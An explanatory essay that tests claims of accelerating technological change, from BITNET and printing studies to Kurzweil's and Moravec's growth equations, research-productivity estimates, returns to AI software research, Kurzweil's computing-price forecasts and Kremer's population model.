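BITNET, an early computer network, connected universities from 1981 and let researchers exchange email and files. In 2008 Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb studied its effect on about 270 American universities, using papers from seven engineering journals. They tracked how often researchers at each pair of universities wrote papers together, and compared pairs where both had joined with pairs where at least one had not. Connection increased collaboration by about 40 percent on average. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, especially from working with top universities nearby.

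Universities may have joined BITNET when their researchers already wanted to collaborate, which would exaggerate its estimated effect. Joint papers can also replace papers that the same people would have written separately, so 40 percent more collaboration doesn't mean 40 percent more discovery. In a 2010 study of 3,114 life scientists, Waverly Ding and colleagues measured output more directly and found that researchers published more once their university had BITNET. Women and scientists outside elite institutions benefited most. Those gains may come more from better access for people who had been left out than from faster progress at the frontier.

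### A higher level or faster growth?

Most of this evidence points to level effects. Growth-rate effects remain possible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

The European cities are the only case with a comparison group and several centuries of data. If early presses had permanently raised city growth by as much as they did in the first century, the advantage should have kept widening. It widened much more slowly:

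| Year | Estimated size advantage of early printing cities | Advantage if the first century's effect had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 21% | 21% |
| 1700 | 30% | 46% |
| 1800 | 35% | 77% |

This looks like a large gain followed by small ones, but many of the comparison cities also had presses by the later centuries, which would narrow the gap even if printing permanently raised growth everywhere. The Thirty Years War (1618–1648) also emptied many German printing cities. In a smaller set of 202 cities with complete records, the advantage in the two later centuries was about half its size in the first, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

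The best hint that printing raised the growth rate of discovery, and not just its level, comes from the handbook of innovations, where steady growth began after 1450. The Wikipedia biographies suggest a single step instead, but the method used fits a flat average to each period, so it can only represent change as steps. Neither series can separate the effect of printing from that of other changes in Europe at the time, and both depend on what later generations chose to record. Book production fits a one-time rise in level better, since its long-term growth rate hardly changed.

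The modern studies cover a few decades at most and usually report one average effect for the whole period. An 18 percent rise in patenting could be the start of faster growth or a lasting one-time increase. The new words in the patents suggest a one-time increase, because inventors near a new library were using ideas that already existed elsewhere, and that kind of gain ends once a region has caught up.

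Local comparisons could also miss a real effect on the growth rate. Suppose a library helps someone in one town invent a better pump. Engineers in the comparison towns soon read about the pump and improve on it, so discovery speeds up in both groups and the difference between them stays small. Measuring that feedback requires data on whole economies or sciences, where there is no unaffected group to compare with.

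One-off gains could still produce acceleration if the intervals between new media kept getting shorter, or if each medium brought a larger gain than the last. The estimates can't show whether the gains are getting larger, because they variously measure city size and the number of patents, citations and joint papers. A study of one medium's effect on discovery also can't show how soon the next medium will arrive.

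## Does knowledge that feeds on itself grow double-exponentially?

Local comparisons can miss feedback, so the alternative is to write an equation for the whole stock of knowledge and compare the resulting growth with the record of whole industries and economies. Kurzweil published such equations in his 2001 essay and revised them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Both versions end in double-exponential growth, but in the main model the feedback alone produces only ordinary exponential growth.

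### Kurzweil's equations

The model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money can buy, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so the feedback exponent is 1. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount and e is about 2.718. If c₁c₂ is 0.07 per year, knowledge doubles about every ten years. In this model, computers help to design better computers, but the percentage growth rate stays constant.

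To make the rate rise, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing. He assumes that N grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N. Because N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, which makes the growth of knowledge double-exponential. Writing exp(x) for e^x, the solution is

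W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)],

with W₀ now just a constant. All of the acceleration comes from N, which follows a timetable that Kurzweil sets from outside the model. If spending on computing levelled off, the growth rate of knowledge would stop rising immediately.

The 2005 appendix has this solution in the correct form. The 2001 essay instead has the formula (C3^(C6t))^(C7t), multiplied by constants, which Kurzweil also calls a double exponential. But raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals C3^(C6C7t²). This is an exponential of t squared, and its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If both formulas give 10 percent growth in year 10, and N doubles every decade, they diverge like this:

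| Year | Growth rate, double exponential | Growth rate, 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 40% | 30% |
| 40 | 80% | 40% |

Sandberg repeats the mistake in his survey, where he states the right equation but gives exp(Ct²) as its solution. Kurzweil's forecasts don't depend on the mistake, because the curve he fits to computing data in his 2001 essay is a true double exponential.

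Sandberg also asks why N should grow independently of W. This is hard to justify under Kurzweil's own law, in which people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective. If N were proportional to W, the model would become dW/dt = aW², and knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg concludes that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because growth is double-exponential if N rises only with the logarithm of W. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore requires that spending either not depend on knowledge or rise very slowly with it.

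### Adding a network effect

The appendix also derives a double exponential from feedback alone. Kurzweil argues that a network such as the internet becomes more valuable to each user as it grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users, n. The network's total value is then proportional to n × log n. He adds a term of this form to the growth of knowledge:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

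He gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), but that function solves the simpler equation dW/dt = W ln W. To solve the equation he printed, let u = ln W. Then du/dt = (dW/dt)/W = 1 + u, so u = Ae^t − 1 and

W = exp(Ae^t − 1),

where A depends on the starting point. The error is harmless, since this is also a double exponential.

The choice of a logarithm matters much more. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed that a network's value is proportional to n². When the internet grows from a million users to a billion, it becomes 1,000 times as valuable to each user by Metcalfe's rule, but only 1.5 times as valuable by Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's estimate is more plausible, because most people have no use for most of the other users. But he offers no evidence that the value of a network determines how fast people make discoveries. If knowledge grew according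 to Metcalfe's rule, the equation would contain W², and knowledge would reach infinity in a finite time.

### Moravec's route to infinity

Kurzweil describes his assumption that V is proportional to W as conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. A circuit that runs twice as fast and an algorithm that needs half as many steps together make a computer four times as fast. Moravec built his model on this multiplication in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay popularised the term "technological singularity".

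Moravec assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people work without help from computers, knowledge grows at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, and computer speed grows exponentially. This is ordinary Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. If computers do all the work instead, then

dW/dt = V = exp(W).

The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero. Speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves. If computers had a speed of 1 with sixteen years left, they would reach 2 with eight years left, 4 with four years left, and infinity at t = 0.

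In what he considered the most realistic version, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

At first this growth is hard to distinguish from Moore's law. Once computers contribute as much as people (V = 1), the equation reaches infinity after exactly one more of the original doubling times. If computer speed doubled every two years when people did nearly all the work, the equation would reach infinity two years after computers matched people's contribution.

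Moravec thought V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. Weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W) and V = W², still produced a singularity. He justified V = W² by supposing that knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers. This is Kurzweil's model with N tied to W. With V = W, growth was only exponential. Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W², and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast to compute.

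He, Kurzweil and Vinge later discussed the mathematics together. Kurzweil said he could find no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow as a power of W above 1. He preferred W ln W, partly because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. But finite resources don't favour either curve, because a double exponential would also outgrow a finite world if it continued for long enough. A quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every ten years exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, within 90 years.

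After the discussion, Moravec replaced his earlier equations with those in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, although an exponent close to 1 puts it far in the future. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), starting from x = 1, has the solution exp(e^t − 1), which never reaches infinity. This is the correct solution to Kurzweil's printed equation. Squaring the factor in brackets changes the solution to exp(t/(1 − t)), which reaches infinity at t = 1.

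### When does growth reach infinity?

A general test covers all these cases. Suppose that knowledge grows as dW/dt = f(W), where f(W) is always positive. Adding a small amount dW then takes a time of dW/f(W), so the time needed to grow from W₀ to infinity is

∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity.

Knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if this integral converges to a finite number. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition.

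For f(W) = aW^p, the integral converges only if p is above 1. The exponent has a simple meaning: doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies the yearly output of new knowledge by 2^p. Suppose the stock starts at 100 and grows by 2 in the first year. Its first three doublings take the following times:

| Feedback exponent p | First doubling | Second | Third | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | never |
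| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | never |
| 1.1 | 33 years | 31 years | 29 years | year 500 |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | year 50 |

With p = 0.5, knowledge speeds up its own growth. Doubling the stock yields 41 percent more new knowledge per year, but the percentage growth rate still falls.

Double-exponential growth only just avoids reaching infinity in a finite time. The integral of 1/(W ln W) is ln ln W, which has no upper limit but grows so slowly that it is only 5.2 at W = 10^80. For W(ln W)², the integral converges, so W reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord gives a case in which W ln W could arise, where each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers because they learn a little from one another. But slight changes in the returns to research end the double-exponential pattern. With W^1.1 ln W, growth reaches infinity in a finite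 time, while with W^0.9 ln W, the percentage growth rate peaks when W is about 22,000 and then declines.

These equations assume that feedback is instantaneous, but it takes time to run an experiment, train a scientist or build a machine. Ord therefore considers feedback that happens in rounds. If each round adds W² to the stock W, a stock of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, which is double-exponential growth. Starting from the same stock, the continuous equation dW/dt = W² would reach infinity after one unit of time.

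If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth cannot reach infinity by then, however strong the feedback. Rounds of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on would allow infinitely many within two years, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could keep shortening towards zero. This is a better argument for double-exponential growth than either of Kurzweil's derivations, but it requires feedback strong enough to make p greater than 1, and the evidence for that is weak.

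### Does each discovery make the next one easier?

In 2008 Magnus Enquist and colleagues noted that historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries have grown exponentially. In their models, passing on culture accurately cannot produce this pattern unless existing culture also makes people more inventive. In the earlier example, a group that invented two techniques per generation and forgot a tenth of its stock levelled off at 20. If each known technique also leads to 0.08 new ones per generation, the stock levels off at 100 instead. If each leads to 0.12, invention outpaces forgetting and growth becomes exponential. The model assumes an exponent of 1, meaning that each technique inspires the same number of new ones however many others exist. Ogburn's objection that recent records are fuller also applies to the historical counts.

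Feedback seems stronger when ideas can be combined. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and 200 make 19,900. If a fixed share of all pairs led to something new every year, doubling the number of ideas would roughly quadruple the output, giving p = 2. In a 1998 paper on "recombinant growth", the American economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that developing and testing each combination takes time and money. In his model, possible combinations eventually far outnumber those that people can afford to develop, and the economy settles at a constant percentage growth rate.

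Charles Jones, another American economist, proposed an equation in 1995 that allows for more people doing research as well as for ideas becoming harder to find. With L as the number of researchers, it is

dW/dt = δL^λW^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones. For a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent is p = 1 − β.

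Kurzweil's model with N is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0. But if β is above zero, exponentially growing resources don't produce a double exponential. The percentage growth rate is δL^λ/W^β, which stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as W^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, knowledge therefore settles at a growth rate of

g = λn/β.

With λ = 1 and β = 2, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year produces 2 percent growth in knowledge. Even a small β turns Kurzweil's double exponential into an ordinary exponential in the long run.

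Data from the United States fit Jones's version better. The number of scientists and engineers doing research there rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. With β = 0 and λ = 1, growth should have become about five times as fast, but the growth rate of income per person showed no lasting increase.

### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues examined the question in more detail in 2020. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for their wages. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), research productivity halved every 13 years in the US economy as a whole. Research effort therefore had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Maintaining Moore's law in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as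 in the early 1970s.

Dividing the yearly decline in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives an estimate of β. For chips, productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors per chip grew by 35 percent, so β is about 0.2 and p about 0.8. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year and output per unit of input grew by about 1.6 percent, so β is about 3 and p about −2. These calculations, which assume λ = 1, suggest that Moore's law stayed exponential because chip companies kept hiring more researchers to offset diminishing returns.

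Bloom and colleagues' result shows that p is below 1, but a fall in research productivity, as they define it, doesn't by itself show that each researcher's absolute output has fallen. Suppose 100 researchers add 10 units a year to a stock of 100, and still add 10 a year when the stock reaches 200. The growth rate has halved, so research productivity has halved too, even though each researcher adds as much as before.

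The economist Benjamin Jones argues that the growing burden of learning, which also limits the accumulation of culture, is one likely cause of the decline.

Some older studies found stronger feedback. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of the exponent on existing ideas that range from 0.02 to 1.44. One study of OECD countries, by Michael Porter and Scott Stern, produced values from 0.02 to 1.19, depending on how they set up the calculation. These estimates vary too much to establish whether p is above or below 1. Studies of this kind often count patents, which vary enormously in importance.

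The choice of measure can also change the apparent shape of growth. In Ord's example, chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players, have risen roughly linearly. But each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the odds have risen exponentially. Knowledge has no natural unit, so the same history might look linear when measured by the number of discoveries and exponential when measured by what they make possible. Some results still hold after a change of scale. Replacing a measure with its square root, for example, changes p but can't move it from one side of 1 to the other. Taking its logarithm can turn double-exponential growth into exponential growth, but can't remove a singularity.

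### Software and AI research

Software is a useful test because programmers can improve it without building new factories. Economists usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. When knowledge and research inputs both grow at steady rates, Jones's formula implies that r equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of the inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both tripled each year, which gives r = 1.

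In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate, in the last row, with earlier ones. The estimate for chess comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the estimates for computer vision and language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
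| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An r of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency. It doesn't mean that p is 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. The exponent changes if the software itself does the research, because more efficient software then amounts to more researchers. L becomes proportional to W, and the feedback exponent rises to

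p = 1 + λ − β.

This is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2. With a fixed human workforce, p is 0.5 and each doubling takes longer than the last. With software doing all the research, and ideas just as hard to find, p is 1.1 and each doubling takes slightly less time than the last.

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but three of the four ranges also include values below 1. Some of the measured progress may come from larger computers rather than better research, which would make the estimates of r too high. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model can also overestimate r if software progress elsewhere contributes.

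Even if r is above 1, other inputs can limit growth. If research needs both thinking and computer experiments, and neither can replace the other, a fixed supply of computers eventually limits growth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that in this case growth explodes only if p would be above 1 even with a constant number of human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. It also notes that training a leading AI model can take three months or more, which limits how short a round of feedback can be.

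Tadepalli adds that software has to take over research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human tasks will slow everything down. Both of his conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, though he does not treat this as a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback in current AI research. For AI progress to accelerate without more people or computers, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. They estimate that the actual increase is roughly 9 percent per point and think this figure is rising, but they rely on staff estimates that are probably too high.

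Feedback alone therefore doesn't determine the shape of growth, and the exponent can change over time. Ord points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on f(W) over its whole range, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether it will.

World population is an example of such a change. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled a loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which means p = 2. The model fitted the long-run record until about 1970. The population took 47 years to double from 2 billion to 4 billion. With p = 2, the next doubling should have taken about 24 years, but it took 48. Technology kept improving, but richer families had fewer children.

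## How can the theory be told apart from a fitted curve?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to the history of world population that predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumes they were joking. Their equation matched the past well but did not explain the curve's shape, so it could not be used to predict when growth would change. Kremer's model produces much the same curve, but only while people use better technology to raise more children. He added that condition after population growth had slowed, though he could cite separate studies showing that richer families have fewer children.

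An explanation of accelerating change should therefore do several things that a curve cannot:

- It should predict data that nobody used to fit it.
- The effect should come after the supposed cause, and a larger cause should have a larger effect.
- Places with more of the cause should show more of the effect, as towns with new libraries did when their patenting rose.
- Some possible result should count against it.

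People often neglect the last requirement. *New report*, which announces a paper on self-improving AI, asks each side in that debate to write down its growth model and state which versions history has already refuted. A plot of milestones against time can't meet the requirement because it doesn't show what causes the trend. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) himself rejected an attempt to extend his plot.

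### What would count against each claim?

The five claims about information carriers do rule some things out:

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and fidelity | A later carrier holds less or copies less accurately | Speech copies less accurately than DNA |
| Better search | Descendants adapt to unfamiliar challenges no faster than their ancestors | Bacteria improved mainly at a familiar challenge |
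| Accumulation | Skills never exceed what one person could invent | Stone tools exceeded this by about 600,000 years ago |
| Feedback | Researchers add no more each year as the stock of knowledge grows | Varies by field; feedback looks weak or negative in the US economy |
| Succession | A carrier takes longer to arrive than the one before, or the first place to have one carrier is not the first to have the next | Both have happened |

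On succession, the second interval in the list by Gillings and colleagues is twice as long as the first. Sumer had writing before China, but China printed first, and the first programmable computers came from Europe and America. These are few cases, and ideas travel between regions, so they don't rule out a looser claim that intervals tend to shrink. But anyone who makes that claim has to say how many exceptions they would allow.

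Kurzweil's version also depends on two terms, "order" and "paradigm shift", that people would need to measure independently of the pace of change. Functional information could measure order, but so far researchers have measured it only for small tasks such as binding one molecule. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Kurzweil's 2005 book extends the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, as a "process of creating patterns of increasing order". Without a measure of order that covers that whole range, almost any history would fit the law.

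Paradigm shifts are easier to date, at least in computing, but the dates don't fit the law well. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade. He dated the transistor to about 1947 and the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, to about 1958, 11 years later. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to continue until as late as 2019, 61 years after the integrated circuit appeared. By his own dates, the latest paradigm lasted more than five times as long as the one before. Someone could rescue the claim by counting smaller changes, such as new chip designs, as paradigm shifts, but the number of shifts would then depend on who was counting.

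### Kurzweil's formula for computing

Computing is the best place to test the law because Kurzweil published a formula with dates. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that their data matched

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours or so. The number 3.4 makes the growth rate itself rise 3.4-fold per century, which shortens the doubling time:

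| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He forecast that this much computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* halved the estimate for the brain but kept all three dates. The curve is so steep that halving the estimate moves each date by only about a year.

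Kurzweil also expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed his figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, in 2013, so that forecast was only three years off. But a supercomputer's speed also depends on how much its owner spends, whereas the formula predicts how much computing power a fixed sum can buy.

Epoch AI has measured this for AI chips by dividing the performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. It multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that chips using different number formats are comparable. In early 2023 a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second, and by the end of 2025 it bought 1.4 × 10^12. If each calculation uses 8 bits, the comparison with the formula is as follows:

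| | Formula, per $1,000 | AI chips, per $1,000 | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^13 | 150 times |
| End of 2025 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.75 × 10^14 | 630 times |

Even the best value among these chips, one of Google's, falls short by a factor of about 240. A dollar in 2000 bought nearly twice as much as one in 2025, so measuring in older dollars would narrow the gap by less than half. Counting the price of whole computers, as Kurzweil did, would widen it, because Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip.

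The gap is widening because real prices are falling more slowly than the formula predicts. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (margin of error 1.4 to 2.3 years). The formula's doubling time is 11 months, well below that range. At 49 percent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2036, about 13 years later than Kurzweil forecast.

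Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The later rate is about what Kurzweil's formula implies, but growth was slower than that over the full three years and over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is one doubling every 1.7 years. The formula implies a factor of more than 700 over those nine years. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found even slower improvement, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.1 years for graphics chips commonly used in AI research and almost every 3 years for the top graphics chips.

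Kurzweil also changed what he was counting where his data ended and his forecasts began. From 2000 on, his figures assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that a factor of 100 equaled about six years of progress. AI chips already do neural-network arithmetic in short number formats, so they should be compared with his full forecast for 2023, even though dividing it by 100 gives about 10^14, close to what they delivered. However, Kurzweil was thinking partly of analog circuits, which the chips in Epoch AI's data don't use.

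Hardware is only part of the cost of computing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better software often brings large gains too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, the price halves every four or five months.

This may be a better measure of what computing is worth to its users, but a defender of the formula can't switch to it after the hardware forecast has failed and count the result as a success. The law also requires the rate to rise, so showing that it is fast isn't enough.

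### Does the formula fit its own explanation?

Kurzweil attributes the rising growth rate to increased spending, and in his main model the two are proportional, so his explanation can be checked against the formula.

According to the formula, the growth rate rose 3.4-fold in the twentieth century, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold, or 1.2 percent a year. The 2005 appendix puts the resources for computing at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.2 percent annual growth, that implies spending of about $280 billion in 1900, when computing consisted of mechanical calculators and the punched-card machines of the US census. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, yet the growth rate of computing power did not rise in proportion. That suggests diminishing returns, as in Charles Jones's equation, and means that the double-exponential curve is not evidence for Kurzweil's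 mechanism.

The model also assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, so the two should grow at the same percentage rate. *What Next?* noted in 1999 that hardware was doubling every 18 months, while the field's scientific literature was doubling about every five years. Counting papers is a crude way to measure knowledge, but it is hard to test the assumption any better because the model doesn't specify a unit for knowledge.

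A sudden fall in spending would be another test. The appendix describes the Great Depression as a fairly weak cycle on top of the economy's exponential growth. If the model is right, cuts in spending on computing during the Depression should have immediately slowed the improvement of computers. Kurzweil's data can hardly show whether this happened, because they include only 49 machines in a century, or about one every two years.

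Computers certainly help engineers design new computers. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes an argument about the chipmaker Intel, whose faster chips run the software that helps its engineers design the next ones. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger. Company growth is not the same as chip performance, but the example shows that a feedback loop can operate without producing acceleration.

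### Faster than exponential?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the most careful statistical support for an accelerating trend. It analyses six historical series, covering the storage, transmission and processing of information and the cost of each. Five of the six began in the nineteenth century. The researchers used only record-breaking performances so that they didn't have to track every device.

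They fitted each series with an equation that allows growth to be slower than exponential, exponential or faster:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants. Differentiating gives dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ), so the feedback exponent p is 1 − λ. If λ is zero, growth is exponential. If λ is negative, p is above 1 and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Nagy and colleagues found that λ was negative in all six series, by more than chance would explain.

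Nagy and colleagues did not conclude that performance would become infinite, which is physically impossible. They also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials with a sudden change in growth rate between them. All three curves fitted the data about equally well. On a score that penalises extra constants, the pair of exponentials beat the original curve in five of the six series, and the original curve beat the double exponential in four. They considered these differences too small to favour any one curve.

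The choice matters because the pair of exponentials describes one speed-up, not a continuing acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus found a break of this kind in computing around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical parts. The curves also diverge enormously when extended. *Appendix L* gives an example in which one doubling of progress takes 14 years, the next takes 7, and so on. The fifteenth takes about eight hours and is complete within 28 years of the start. Nagy and colleagues warned that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future, and the slower improvement in chip prices since then supports their caution. However, that evidence comes from different machines and covers only one of the six measures.

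Growth can also accelerate without feedback. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive their equation by assuming that an innovation has many requirements and is complete only when the last one is met. Depending on the statistics of the slowest requirement, growth can be faster than exponential, exponential or slower, even though no innovation in the derivation speeds up another.

This kind of growth also appears outside information technology. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) found a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, over about 800 years. Finding it required a formula, derived from the data, that combined several features of each weapon. The energy of the arrow or bullet alone showed no such trend. Whether a technology appears to accelerate can therefore depend on the choice of measure.

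Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* describes a comparison of 62 technologies, many of which improved predictably. The improvement may come from the passage of time, as in Moore's law, or from experience in making the product. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. If that percentage is 20 and total production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20 percent every two years, exactly as it would if time were the cause.

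MIT News reports that the two laws fit past data equally well. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) explains that they are mathematically equivalent as long as total production grows exponentially. To tell them apart, researchers need a product whose production has stopped growing exponentially. If practice causes improvement, the product should then improve more slowly too.

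Rising spending probably explains a good deal of the smooth trend in chips. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every three years, and keeping Moore's law going has also taken far more researchers over time.

### More people, more ideas

Population growth could explain much of history's acceleration without any new medium. In Kremer's model, population and technology increase each other. He assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size.

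He tested this with estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. Each additional billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The relationship is simple enough to check against individual periods:

| From the year | Population | Growth implied | Growth estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
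| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

A single constant fits the data well from 1500 to 1900 and acceptably in most other periods. It fits badly for 5000 BCE, when farming was spreading and growth was about ten times as fast as predicted from population alone.

Kremer's population figures also allow a rough test of information carriers. If writing or printing had sped up technology, population should have grown faster after its invention. Growth was about 0.07 percent a year in the fourth millennium BCE, before or just as the first tablets appeared, and slightly lower in each of the next two millennia. As printing spread in the century after 1500, growth was only a little faster than in the century before. The population record therefore shows no visible jump after either invention,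 though this doesn't rule out an effect, since few people could read and population is a crude measure of technology.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have sped up its own growth independently of population. To match the population record, the feedback exponent for technology would then have to be about 4. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so with that exponent its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not.

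Kremer's best evidence comes from regions that rising seas separated around 10,000 BCE. If population drives technology, then larger regions, which had more people to begin with, should have advanced further. He adjusted the model to match the Old World, then used it to predict how densely people would live elsewhere:

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
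| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | fitted |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.031 |

The level of technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had neither of those tools. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 24. A fifth region, tiny Flinders Island, lost its last inhabitants about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Including it lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

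The order is impressive, but there are only five regions, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. *Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) presents evidence against a population effect. Genetic diversity suggests that sub-Saharan Africa had more people than Eurasia or the Americas for most of human history, yet farming began later there than in any other region.

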